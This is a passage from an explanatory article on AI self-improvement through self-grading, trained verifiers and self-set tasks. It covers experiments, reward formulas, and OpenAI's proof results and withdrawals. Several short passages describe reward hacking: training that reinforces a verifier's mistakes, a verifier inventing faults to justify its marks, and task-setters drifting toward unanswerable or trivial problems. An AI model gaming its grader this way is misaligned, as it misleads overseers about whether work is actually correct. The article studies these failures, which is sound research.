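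Other results from Song and colleagues fit this explanation. Over the rounds, the Qwen model became more likely to solve a question in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many. It was settling on a single answer per question, which was sometimes wrong. This narrowing disappeared when the researchers replaced the model's verdicts with the answer key. It returned when they used a 72-billion-parameter model as the verifier, because that model also accepted some wrong answers.

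The arithmetic also suggests combining verifiers that make different errors. Two independent verifiers with the same rates would each multiply the odds by 4.5, for a combined factor of about 20, which would turn 1% into 17%. Song and colleagues found that different ways of asking one model for a verdict agreed only weakly, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.39. Keeping only the answers that passed every check improved results in nearly all cases. But some errors will pass all the checks, so combining verifiers delays the limit but doesn't remove it.

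Gains can also shrink when the verifier makes no errors. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) repeatedly trained a model on its own solutions to problems that a program could check. The share of easy problems the model solved within eight attempts rose by 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On harder problems, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. The gains shrank in all four runs of the training. The paper attributes the slowdown on easy problems to the model having run out of problems within its reach, so better verification would not have helped.

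### A model of the solver and the verifier

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the whole process with two equations. They measure the model by its uncertainty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to its own answers, so lower is better. *U*ₛ is the average uncertainty of its ordinary answers (the solver). *U*ᵥ is the average for answers chosen from 16 attempts by the model's own scores and confidence (the verifier). *D* is the difference, *U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ. With *n* for the amount of training,

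d*U*ₛ/d*n* = −α(*kD* − *b*)

d*U*ᵥ/d*n* = −β(*kD* − *b*)

The difference between solver and verifier drives both to improve, the solver at a speed set by α and the verifier at a speed set by β. The constants *k* and *b* say how strongly the difference acts and how large it has to be to have any effect. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d*D*/d*n* = −(α − β)(*kD* − *b*)

If α is larger than β, the solver catches up with the verifier. *D* falls exponentially towards *b*/*k*, where improvement stops. Over the whole process, starting from a difference *D*₀, the solver improves by

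α/(α − β) · (*D*₀ − *b*/*k*)

This example sets *b* to zero for simplicity. If the verifier never improves (β = 0), the solver improves by exactly the initial difference and then stops. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the solver's total improvement is twice the initial difference, and at nine-tenths of the speed it is ten times. If the two improve equally fast, the difference never closes and the equations have no stopping point. The plateau therefore follows from Sun and colleagues' assumption that the solver improves faster than the verifier. A proponent of closed loops can dispute that assumption while accepting the equations.

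In the experiments, exponential curves closely fitted the uncertainty of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini over ten passes through the training questions, with *R*² above 0.9. That is fairly weak support, because many processes that level off would fit such a curve. Choosing the answer that the model is most confident about also nearly guarantees that the verifier will have lower uncertainty than the solver. Accuracy did improve, though, from 30.3% to 43.9% on the competition problems Phi-4-mini trained on.

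Sun and colleagues also tried adding 3,000 answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. This raised a small Llama model's accuracy on competition problems from 49.2% to about 51.4%, but lowered it from 87.0% to about 85.8% on grade-school problems, where DeepSeek's answers were no better than the ones Llama already picked out for itself. Adding the outside answers early or late in training made little difference, as long as the model had time to learn from them.

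### Does better solving bring better judging?

If training a model to solve problems also made it a better judge, β would be close to α and the loop could run for a long time. The early evidence was discouraging. Around 2023, researchers had high hopes for self-correction, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer without retraining. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) reports repeated trials of one such method, Self-Refine, with no answer key to indicate when to stop. On one of nine benchmarks, accuracy fell from 53.7% after two rounds of revision to 22.1% after four. On most of the others, it moved by a few points in either direction. A model that wrongly judges a good answer to be faulty will replace it with a worse one.

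Reasoning models such as R1 check their work as they go, but Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, cite analyses suggesting that this checking rarely changes the final answer. To find out whether solving and judging improve together, they trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps. They rewarded one version for solving mathematics problems and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch.

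The researchers then asked the models to judge another model's solutions. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

| Model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not improve a model's judgement. This holds for the two smaller models, but the largest, with 7 billion parameters, gained 4.4 points in judgement from training to solve, almost as much as from training to judge. Judgement may start to improve with solving once a model is big enough, or the largest model's gain may be noise. Three models are too few to tell, and the experiment covered only mathematics.

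Transfer worked better in the other direction. Models trained only to judge answers solved new problems about as well as models trained to solve them, with average accuracies of 21.7% against 20.2% for the smallest model, 29.5% against 28.5% for the middle one and 38.4% against 38.9% for the largest. They also wrote much shorter answers, and the 7-billion-parameter model used about a quarter as many tokens per answer as its counterpart trained to solve. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave higher average accuracy than training only to solve at every size, by at most 2.5 points.

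Training to judge also made the models' verdicts more useful for answering questions. Before this training, adding the smallest model's own verdicts to a majority vote over many answers mostly hurt or made no difference. Afterwards it mostly helped, but the gains were small. The largest, 3.4 points, was on a 30-question test, so it amounts to one more right answer.

The experiment relied on answer keys to determine whether each verdict was correct, so it was not a closed loop. It does show that judgement can improve with direct training, and that a developer can use one answer key for two kinds of training. It doesn't show whether a model could improve its judgement without a key. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, found that a model can often catch its own errors when it sees a reference solution but miss them when it doesn't.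 They trained a grader to close this gap, but that method also depends on having reference solutions.

### Training on self-checked answers

The best recent evidence for self-grading comes from *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026). Lee and Liang gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models about 88,000 questions in mathematics, science and programming, without answers, tools or help from a stronger model. These models had already gone through reasoning training, unlike the base models that Song and colleagues tested.

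For each question, the model wrote eight solutions and put each one through three checks. First, it read the solution alone, guessed the question, and compared its guess with the real one. This catches solutions that answer a different question from the one asked. Second, it looked for errors of fact and logic. Third, it judged whether the answer was correct. The model ran each check five times and kept a solution only if it passed every time. It then trained on the solutions it had kept.

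The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 59.3% to 69.3% on the 2026 AIME, a competition held after Alibaba released the model, and from 39.3% to 46.0% on another mathematics contest. The average gain was 8.4 points; the abstract's figure of 16.7 is the sum of the two gains. The model also gained an average of 5.6 points on two science tests and 4.2 on two programming tests. A smaller model and a larger one also improved, but gained less in mathematics (3.2 and 4.6 points).

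The gains depended heavily on the filter. In programming, a model that trained on its own unfiltered solutions ended up worse than it started. In mathematics, asking five times whether a solution was correct gave a gain of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 for checks that looked for different faults. The odds calculation predicts this advantage if each check has its own blind spots. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) found something similar using programs as checkers. How much a model gained from searching among its own programs depended on the filter's precision, the share of accepted programs that were correct.

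Lee and Liang also ran the three checks at test time, without any training. The 4-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each test question, checked them and returned one that passed, using up to 168 model calls per question. It scored 68.0% and 45.3% on the two mathematics contests. The trained model did slightly better with a single call, so training had provided nearly all the benefit of the filter. In Song and colleagues' terms, the training error ε was close to zero, and the gap limits the next gain.

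This shows fairly convincingly that a model can improve from its own verdicts, and by more than the 2024 measurements suggested, although the comparison is loose because the models, tests and filters all differed. The process also had some outside help, since people had collected the questions and Lee and Liang used tests with known answers to choose which version of each trained model to keep. Above all, they ran only one round. Song and colleagues found that saturation set in during the second and third rounds, and a model that has trained on everything its three checks accept may have little left to learn from them.

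### Is checking easier than doing in general?

People often defend self-grading on the principle that checking work is easier than doing it. Computer science has a precise version of this principle. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP are not in P. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. Finding the two primes is practically impossible, while checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

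The objection is that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this example can't show that solutions are easy to check in general. For some other problems, checking an answer is harder than producing one. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Cook's primes provide another example. Anyone with the right software can find two large primes and multiply them, but a person who receives only the product has no known practical way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors.

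One reply is that a checker can reject a submission and ask for one that is easier to check. Someone who asks for a program that stops, and receives one that is impossible to follow, can ask for a simpler one. Someone who asks for a product of two primes can ask for the primes as well. For any yes-or-no problem, the checker can also ignore the submitted argument and work out the answer from scratch, so checking need never be harder than solving. This seems to match everyday experience, since reviewing a paper takes less time than writing it, and auditors catch frauds with a fraction of the effort that went into them.

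The counter-argument is that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. Very few people would agree to review if missing an error carried the death penalty, though defenders of the principle point out that very few would write papers under that rule either. A checker who must catch every fault has to consider every way the work could be wrong, while someone trying to deceive the checker needs only one fault to go unnoticed. On this view, it is easier to write secure software than to confirm that a stranger's software is secure.

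Defenders answer that a security hole is hard to find but easy to confirm once somebody else has found it, often by carrying out the attack. One AI system could search for faults while another system, or a person, confirmed them. Defenders also point to a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, where the tricks are fairly easy to recognise once someone has explained them. But confirming ten faults does not show that there is no eleventh. Skeptics add that people would rarely notice a fault too subtle for anyone to recognise, so the lack of known examples proves little. Defenders think this dismisses the evidence too quickly, because one can check how common faults are that took experts ten or a hundred hours to recognise.

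The adversarial cases matter even for a model that grades itself and is not trying to deceive anyone, because training has a similar effect. It makes an answer more likely whenever the verifier accepts it, even by mistake, so over many rounds it finds and reinforces the verifier's errors. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on training AI agents to write software, argues that checking such agents' work has become harder than producing it. Every verifier only approximates what the person wanted, and optimising against it widens the gap between them.

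The verifier in a self-grading loop can also send work back. Suppose it rejects everything it cannot follow completely, so that it accepts only 30% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. The odds multiplier rises from 4.5 to 30, and a pool of answers that is 1% right becomes 23% right instead of 4%. But the verifier then discards nearly 99% of the answers, so the model has to write many more. Lee and Liang combined strict checking with few attempts per question and had too little left to train on. A strict verifier also rejects right answers it cannot understand, so the loop will not reinforce them, however often the model produces them.

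## Training graders for work that no program can check

A model that judges its own answers keeps the errors it fails to detect. A better judge could catch more of them, but training one requires its own source of information about which judgments are correct.

### Judging against an answer key

The simplest source of training labels is a set of problems with known answers. For *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) had a reasoning model write 16 solutions to each of many competition mathematics problems, and a program labelled each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known one. They then used reinforcement learning to train a verifier to reason at length about a solution and judge it right or wrong. The reward was +1 if the verdict matched the label and −1 otherwise.

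Shi and Jin left out problems that the solver always got right or always got wrong. With those included, the verifier could do well by accepting solutions to easy-looking problems and rejecting solutions to hard-looking ones, without finding any errors. Without this filtering, the verifier's verdicts were less accurate.

On solutions to the 2024 AIME, training raised the verifier's accuracy from 62.5% to 94.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini, without this training, scored 80.9%. Shi and Jin used that contest to pick the final version of their model, so the 2025 contest is the fairer test. There, the accuracy of a majority vote over many verdicts levelled off at about 96%. More votes did not remove the remaining errors, because the verifier makes them consistently. It also made mistakes on easier problems, misjudging 17 of 64 solutions to one that the solver got right 67% of the time.

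They then used the verdicts to choose among a solver's answers. With *N* solutions to a problem and *M* verdicts on each, answer *a* gets the score

*r*(*a*) − α ln(*NM*) / (*N*ₐ*M* + 1)

Here *r*(*a*) is the average verdict on solutions that reach *a*, *N*ₐ is the number of such solutions, and α is a constant set to 0.1. The second term penalises answers that few solutions support. A solver with 32 billion parameters scored 54.2% on the 2025 AIME in one attempt, 70% by taking the most common answer, and 83.3% by using this score to choose among 256 solutions. A perfect judge would have reached 93.3%.

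On four problems, only one of the 256 solutions was right, and the verifier picked it out in one case. Shi and Jin attribute the three failures to weak spatial reasoning. Finding a single right solution among 256 is also hard in general, because a verifier that accepts 4% of the wrong solutions lets about ten of them through with the right one.

The training data contained no proofs, so Shi and Jin tested the verifier on ten olympiad proofs that experts had also marked. It accepted both sound proofs and rejected seven of the eight flawed ones. This is encouraging, but ten proofs is a very small sample, and a verifier that rejected every proof would have been right on eight of the ten.

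The results on NuminaMath, a public collection that includes problems and solutions written by a model, are more useful for closed loops. The verifier judged nearly half of a sample of 8,192 of these to be faulty. Shi and Jin checked ten of the lowest-scoring ones by hand, and all ten were faulty. NuminaMath's developers had separately found that this synthetic data slightly hurt the models they trained on it.

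### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

A label of "wrong" does not tell a verifier where the error is. Wu and Raghunathan get that information from the model itself, which finds its errors more easily when it can see a reference solution. They give one copy of the model (the teacher) the problem, a flawed attempt and that solution. The student is the same model without the reference, and training moves its comments towards the teacher's by reducing

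*D*( *V*(*z*|*x*,*y*), *T*(*z*|*x*,*y*,*s*) ) + λ*L*

*V* is the student's probability of writing the verdict and comments *z* on attempt *y* at problem *x*. *T* is the teacher's probability of writing *z* when it also has the solution *s*. *D* measures how far apart *V* and *T* are. *L* is a penalty for verdicts that disagree with the answer key, and λ sets its weight.

Wu and Raghunathan tested the trained verifier in a loop of up to 20 rounds, in which Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote a solution, the verifier commented, and the model revised. On mathematics problems that the model had solved in fewer than a fifth of its attempts, its accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On science questions that it had never solved in the initial trials, the trained verifier raised accuracy from 1.5% to 21.0%, and the untrained one raised it only to 2.1%. Qwen3-235B, which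 is some 30 times larger, scored 8.0% on those questions by itself, though in one attempt rather than up to 20 rounds.

The gain came from better comments as well as better verdicts. When the researchers replaced the verifier's verdicts with correct ones and varied only the comments, the trained verifier's comments led to scores 3.2 points higher than the untrained verifier's on the easier group of mathematics problems.

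Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator inside this loop, starting with a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under ordinary training against the answer key. They kept the verifier fixed and rewarded the generator when its final revision had the right answer. The generator's first attempts, made before any verifier feedback, also improved. Accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the rest. The same amount of extra training without the verifier produced no gain.

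It is tempting to credit the trained verifier, but another of their experiments suggests that the loop did most of the work. These are the accuracies on both groups of problems together:

| Generator training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key only, until gains stopped | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with the model's own untrained comments | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained verifier's comments | 31.2% | 43.3% |

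The model's own comments produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts. The version that uses them needs no reference solutions, which is good for self-improvement, but it still needs reference answers because the reward in all three rows comes from the answer key.

The experiment also offers a little evidence on whether solving and judging improve together. Training Qwen3-8B to solve problems made it only marginally better at checking its own solutions. The researchers ran only one round of generator training, with one fixed verifier, so it is unknown whether a second round would bring another gain.

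### Marking proofs in ordinary language

An answer key doesn't help in grading a proof, which may have no final answer to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and often rate them as valid. The DeepSeek team therefore trained a verifier on scores from human experts.

A model wrote proofs for 17,503 problems, mostly from mathematics contests. Experts marked a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier had to list the faults in a proof and then mark it. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the expert's mark and *s*′ was the verifier's.

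This reward depends only on the mark, so a verifier that gave a bad proof 0 could invent the faults it listed without losing any reward. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts mark the verifier's written analyses as well, and used those marks to train a second grader, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the listed faults exist and justify the mark. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the marks.

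The generator then trained to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. Provided the format is correct, its reward is

0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)*m*

Now *s* is the verifier's mark for the proof, *s*′ is the mark the generator gives its own proof, and *m* is the meta-verifier's score for that self-assessment. If the proof is worthless and the generator gives it full marks, the reward is 0. If the generator correctly marks it as worthless, it can earn 0.24. A sound proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The generator therefore does best by finding and repairing faults and accurately reporting any that remain.

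As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to find them. DeepSeek gradually automated the marking by collecting many independent analyses of each proof. A proof received the lowest mark that any analysis gave it if several analyses agreed on that mark and the meta-verifier confirmed the faults they listed. It received 1 if no analysis found a genuine fault. DeepSeek discarded the unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human marking entirely, and Shao and colleagues say its marks agreed well with expert judgement.

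If a single analysis has a 10% chance of catching a certain flaw in a proof, 64 independent analyses have a 99.9% chance of catching it at least once. But analyses from one model tend to miss the same flaws, and a proof with a flaw that the model never catches will pass all 64 and enter the training data as correct.

In the strongest test, the model kept a pool of 64 proofs per problem, obtained 64 analyses of each, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Human experts then marked the top proofs. The model fully solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. It also beat GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on DeepSeek's own set of 91 problems, but this is much weaker evidence than the expert-marked results because the marks came from the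 verifier that the model had been trained to satisfy.

Wu and Raghunathan added a meta-verifier in their own setting, using GPT-5.2 in place of DeepSeek's, and saw little effect. GPT-5.2 had no special training for the task, so the result is weak evidence about a trained meta-verifier.

### OpenAI's olympiad result

OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an unreleased model had also solved five of the six IMO problems. According to the company's account in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language under contest time limits, without code or internet access, and three former IMO winners independently marked them at 35 points out of 42. OpenAI said the model was a general-purpose reasoning model with no specific training for the olympiad. Jerry Tworek, a researcher there, said the same reinforcement-learning system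 had helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that came second in a programming contest. The company did not disclose the design, the cost or the training data.

The term "universal verifier" comes from the press. The Information, a technology news site, reported in August 2025 that OpenAI was developing a system of that name, in which one model checks another's answers during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's statements about the olympiad, as The Decoder relays them, do not mention a universal verifier.

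It is reasonable to infer that such a verifier lay behind the olympiad result, because training on long proofs requires somebody or something to mark them. The mathematician Terence Tao had said only a month earlier that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those." But OpenAI may instead have trained on problems with checkable answers and found that the skill carried over to proofs, as Heimdall's skill at judging seems to have done. Shao and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's gold-medal performance at the same olympiad as proof that language models can verify complex proofs. That performance shows that a model can write such proofs, but not whether a model grader was responsible.

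### Are proofs hard to check?

How far these results support self-grading depends partly on whether a program can check proofs, as it can sudoku but not essays. In principle, anyone can rewrite a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program will then check every step. At the beginning of August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least ten years. According to Quartz, all ten had complete Lean proofs. In September, the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. If formalising a proof typically takes a fifth as long as finding it, proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check.

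Most proofs are not written in Lean, and until somebody translates them, an expert has to check them. In February 2026 OpenAI attempted ten research problems set by specialists, and it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that for such problems "correctness is hard to establish without expert review." A translation into Lean may also not match the original proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge, which found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Lean guarantees only the statement in the code, so a person still has to confirm that it is the statement people wanted proved.

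Grading a proof that hasn't been translated into a formal language is hard, so DeepSeek's verifier is an achievement. But its success with proofs is weak evidence that similar graders would work for legal advice or fiction, because proofs have a definite standard of correctness on which experts mostly agree, and a formal checker could in principle catch the grader's mistakes.

### The 722 manuscripts

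On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had received roughly 4,000 problems, and that a typical result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, which a program can check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). For the rest, readers had only the written argument. People can hardly have read so many manuscripts closely before publication, so a model probably judged many of the unformalised proofs, although that is a guess.

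Errors were found within a day of release, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. One of the withdrawn manuscripts had a sign error that invalidated its central argument, and the other two relied on the same construction, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair the proofs. The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or revised after one day, out of 722, can only be a lower limit on the number with faults.

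A sign error like this should prevent a Lean proof from compiling, so the three withdrawn results had presumably not been checked in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the unformalised proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

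In a closed loop, a mistake like the one that spread to two further manuscripts could spread much more widely. In Schaul's Riemann example, Lean keeps false lemmas out of the agent's collection. A model grader would let some in, and every proof that relied on one would look as sound as the lemma did.

A formal proof in Lean does not establish that a result is new or that the question was important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (the count after the withdrawals) points out. Several mathematicians also suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specific or ran against expert opinion. OpenAI did not answer a magazine's question about this. If they are right, the model was already setting some of its own tasks, and people judged afterwards whether those tasks were worth solving.

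### Turning open-ended work into a checkable game

No proof checker like Lean exists for summaries or stories. A common substitute is a rubric reward, where a model grades each answer against a list of written criteria and its score becomes the training reward. The information in that reward comes from whoever wrote the criteria and from the grader's ability to apply them. The grader's ability can end up limiting the generator, and the developer has to pay to run the grader on every answer.

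In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) avoid scoring quality directly by changing the task so that it contains a hidden fact a program can check. Their task is based on the party game *Who Is the Spy?* Five players, all copies of one model, summarise the same government report, but the spy's copy of the report is missing a continuous 20%. The players then read all five summaries and vote for the one they think the spy wrote. The program has a record of which player was the spy, so it can reward every correct vote exactly.

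The reward for writing depends on the votes received. If the spy gets *m* votes and the other four writers average *c*, the spy's reward is −β(*m* − *c*). Another writer who gets *v* votes receives

(β/4)(*m* − *c*) − λ(*v* − *c*)

where β and λ are constants. Suppose the spy gets three votes and one of the others gets two, so that *c* is 0.5. The spy's reward is −2.5β, the other suspect's is 0.625β − 1.5λ, and the remaining three writers get 0.625β + 0.5λ each. The rewards add up to zero, so a writer gains only by looking better informed than the others.

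In this game, the program checks the voters, but the writers' reward depends only on the voters' opinions, which can be wrong. The design assumes that training keeps the voters good at spotting missing information, and that missing information is a fair stand-in for poor quality. The second assumption seems sound for summaries but is less obvious for stories, because a writer with the full prompt can still write a dull story.

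The results are better than that objection would suggest. Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous stories written in response to 400 prompts. They preferred the game-trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to its untrained version in 80% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 85% on the other. GPT-4o judged the comparisons with models trained on rubric scores. The game-trained model won 59.3% and 56.2% of these when a 27-billion-parameter model had provided the scores, and 48.9% and 48.2% when GPT-4o had. GPT-4o may have favoured the model trained on its own scores. The outside graders cost about $200 and $900, whereas the game needed none.

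Wang and colleagues also applied the game to mathematics, with the players writing and solving problems based on a text, and tested training only one side. Accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 68.2% to 79.5% when writers and voters trained in turn. It leveled off at about 72% when the voters were frozen, and barely changed when only the voters trained. This fits the theory that a self-training loop keeps producing gains for longer when the verifier improves along with the solver.

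Training on one kind of work helped with some other kinds but not all. A model trained on summaries also wrote better stories, and one trained on stories wrote slightly better summaries. The model trained on mathematics got worse at both, and its stories beat the untrained model's only 40.9% of the time. This supports Reed's claim that skill from checkable subjects does not spread to uncheckable ones, though the evidence comes from a single small model.

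### What each method takes from outside

| Method | Outside information for training | What scores new work |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-key verifier (Shi and Jin) | Competition problems and their final answers | The trained verifier, when choosing among solutions |
| Teacher with the solution (Wu and Raghunathan) | Problems, worked solutions and final answers | The answer key, with comments from the verifier |
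| Proof verifier (Shao and colleagues) | 17,503 problems; expert marks for proofs and for analyses of proofs | The verifier, which also had automatic labels in the last two rounds |
| Rubric reward | Prompts, written criteria and an outside model grader | The outside grader |
| Hidden-role game (Wang and colleagues) | Documents or prompts, and a rule for hiding part of them | Votes by copies of the model |

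The two verifiers trained on answers and solutions depend on problems that people had already solved. DeepSeek's verifier needed experts to read proofs at first, but its last two rounds used no new marks, which makes it the strongest of these cases for reducing human judgement over time. The game needs no marks. Its outside information is the text itself and the researchers' decision that working without part of a text is a good proxy for doing the work badly. A developer would have to find a suitable proxy for each new kind of work.

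## Do models that set their own tasks keep improving?

Most graders for open-ended work still learn from problems that people have written or collected. A closed loop must generate its own problems and make them harder as the model improves. Developers usually use a copy of the model, called the task-setter, to write them.

### Rewarding the task-setter

Suppose the generator attempts a problem 16 times and a program finds that a share *p* of the attempts are right. One simple reward for the task-setter is

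*r* = 1 − 2|*p* − ½|

The reward is 1 when half the attempts succeed, 0.5 when a quarter or three-quarters do, and 0 when all or none do. The task-setter therefore gets the highest reward for problems whose verdicts give the generator the most information. Once the generator solves a problem every time, the reward falls to 0, and the task-setter has to write a harder one. The hope is that a language model will keep improving this way, as AlphaZero did by playing an equally strong opponent.

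The formula works only if *p* can be measured reliably. When no program can check the answers, developers may instead estimate *p* from how many attempts agree with the most common answer. Sixteen attempts at a hard but well-posed yes-or-no question may split evenly, but so may 16 attempts at "Did the farmer sell more eggs on Tuesday?" when the question gives no sales figures. Both questions then earn the task-setter the same reward. Unanswerable questions are easier to write, so training pushes the task-setter towards them.

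*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) considers rewarding sequences that its model predicts poorly. This reward has a related problem, because a task-setter can make any sequence harder to predict by adding random bytes, from which the model learns nothing.

Even an accurate *p* does not prevent the task-setter from repeating itself. If a puzzle about two trains earns the full reward, so do a hundred rewordings of it, at least until the generator has learned to solve it. Rewarding the task-setter for every solution that passes the checker instead leads to trivial tasks, because it scores most reliably by asking for things the generator can already do.

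### With a program checking the answers

AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, used a proof checker throughout. In July 2024 DeepMind announced that AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, with some solutions taking up to three days. People first translated the problems into Lean. AlphaProof then generated variations of each problem and trained on them until it could prove the original. Because these variations started from good problems written by people, AlphaProof had less room to drift than a system that invents tasks from scratch. The result is a single score at the end of a long run, so it doesn't show whether later training improved the system less than earlier training did.

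Absolute Zero, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues released in 2025, starts without a set of training tasks. The model writes small reasoning tasks about code and solves them, and a separate program checks both the tasks and the answers by running the code. For example, the model might have to predict what a short program outputs for a given input.

The evidence on how far this carries over to other work is discouraging but not conclusive. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) compared the released Absolute Zero model, built on Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with Alibaba's own instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5. Absolute Zero scored slightly higher on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems (74.4% against 73.5%) but much lower on the hardest mathematics problems (32.8% against 49.7%), word problems with tables (68.8%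 against 91.9%) and logic puzzles (5.1% against 18.1%). The 74.4% comes from Absolute Zero's developers, while its lower scores come from the new tests. Qi and colleagues warn that this is not a controlled comparison, because Absolute Zero started from a base model that had not learned to follow instructions. Without the base model's scores, the figures do not show how much the self-set tasks added.

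Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, ran a better-controlled experiment with a stricter checker, Verus, which proves properties of Rust programs. The task-setter writes a specification, which states what inputs a program must accept and what must be true of its output. The generator writes the program and a proof, and Verus accepts the program only if it meets the specification for every permitted input. Ordinary tests are much weaker. If the only test of a prime-number checker is the number 3, a program that returns true for 3 and false for everything else will pass.

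The generator was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Wilf and colleagues started it on 274 specifications derived from human-written problems, without the human solutions. In each round, the generator attempted every specification ten times. The researchers labelled a specification easy if at least 80% of the attempts passed, medium from 20% up to 80%, hard below 20%, and impossible if none passed. They then showed the task-setter 12 labelled examples, three of each kind, and asked for a new specification at a given level. Only these examples steered the task-setter, which received no reward or training. At the end of each round, the researchers retrained the original Qwen model on verified solutions, keeping at most one per specification.

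These are the percentages of problems that the resulting models solved in a single attempt. The first set contains the 274 starting specifications, and the other two contain problems that the loop never saw:

| Training | Starting set | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with 50 worked examples in the prompt | 24.1 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Starting specifications only | 34.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Full loop | 65.6 | 25.3 | 16.2 |
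| Loop without checking solutions | 31.8 | 11.3 | 7.8 |
| Loop without difficulty labels | 60.2 | 23.0 | 13.8 |
| Loop with the same examples every time | 55.0 | 20.3 | 14.3 |

When the researchers trained a model on every solution to its self-set tasks without checking any, it did about as well as one trained only on the starting specifications, and worse on HumanEval. Verification mattered far more than difficulty labels, which gave only loose control over difficulty. Specifications meant to be easy had an average pass rate of 55%, compared with 36% for those meant to be hard. Repetition was a larger problem. Only 29% of the specifications were unique when every prompt used the same examples, compared with 45% when the examples changed.

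Wilf and colleagues report gains of up to 9.6 times, but this figure overstates the loop's improvement. It comes from a second experiment, in which they started the loop from the specifications in the MBPP test itself. The loop reached 36.8%, which they divided by a baseline's 3.8%, but that baseline had done worse than the untrained model, which scored 6.5%.

The loop improved more when the same number of new problems was split over more rounds. With 1,000 new problems, one round gave 21.0% on the starting set and five rounds gave 42.3%. A single round with 4,000 problems gave only 28.0%. So improving the generator before asking it for new tasks helped, beyond the benefit of having more tasks. Returns shrank with scale, though. An eightfold increase in problems per round, from 4,000 to 32,000, raised the score from 59.5% to 74.3%, about five points per doubling. On HumanEval, which the loop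 had not started from, the same increase made almost no difference (14.4% and 14.3%).

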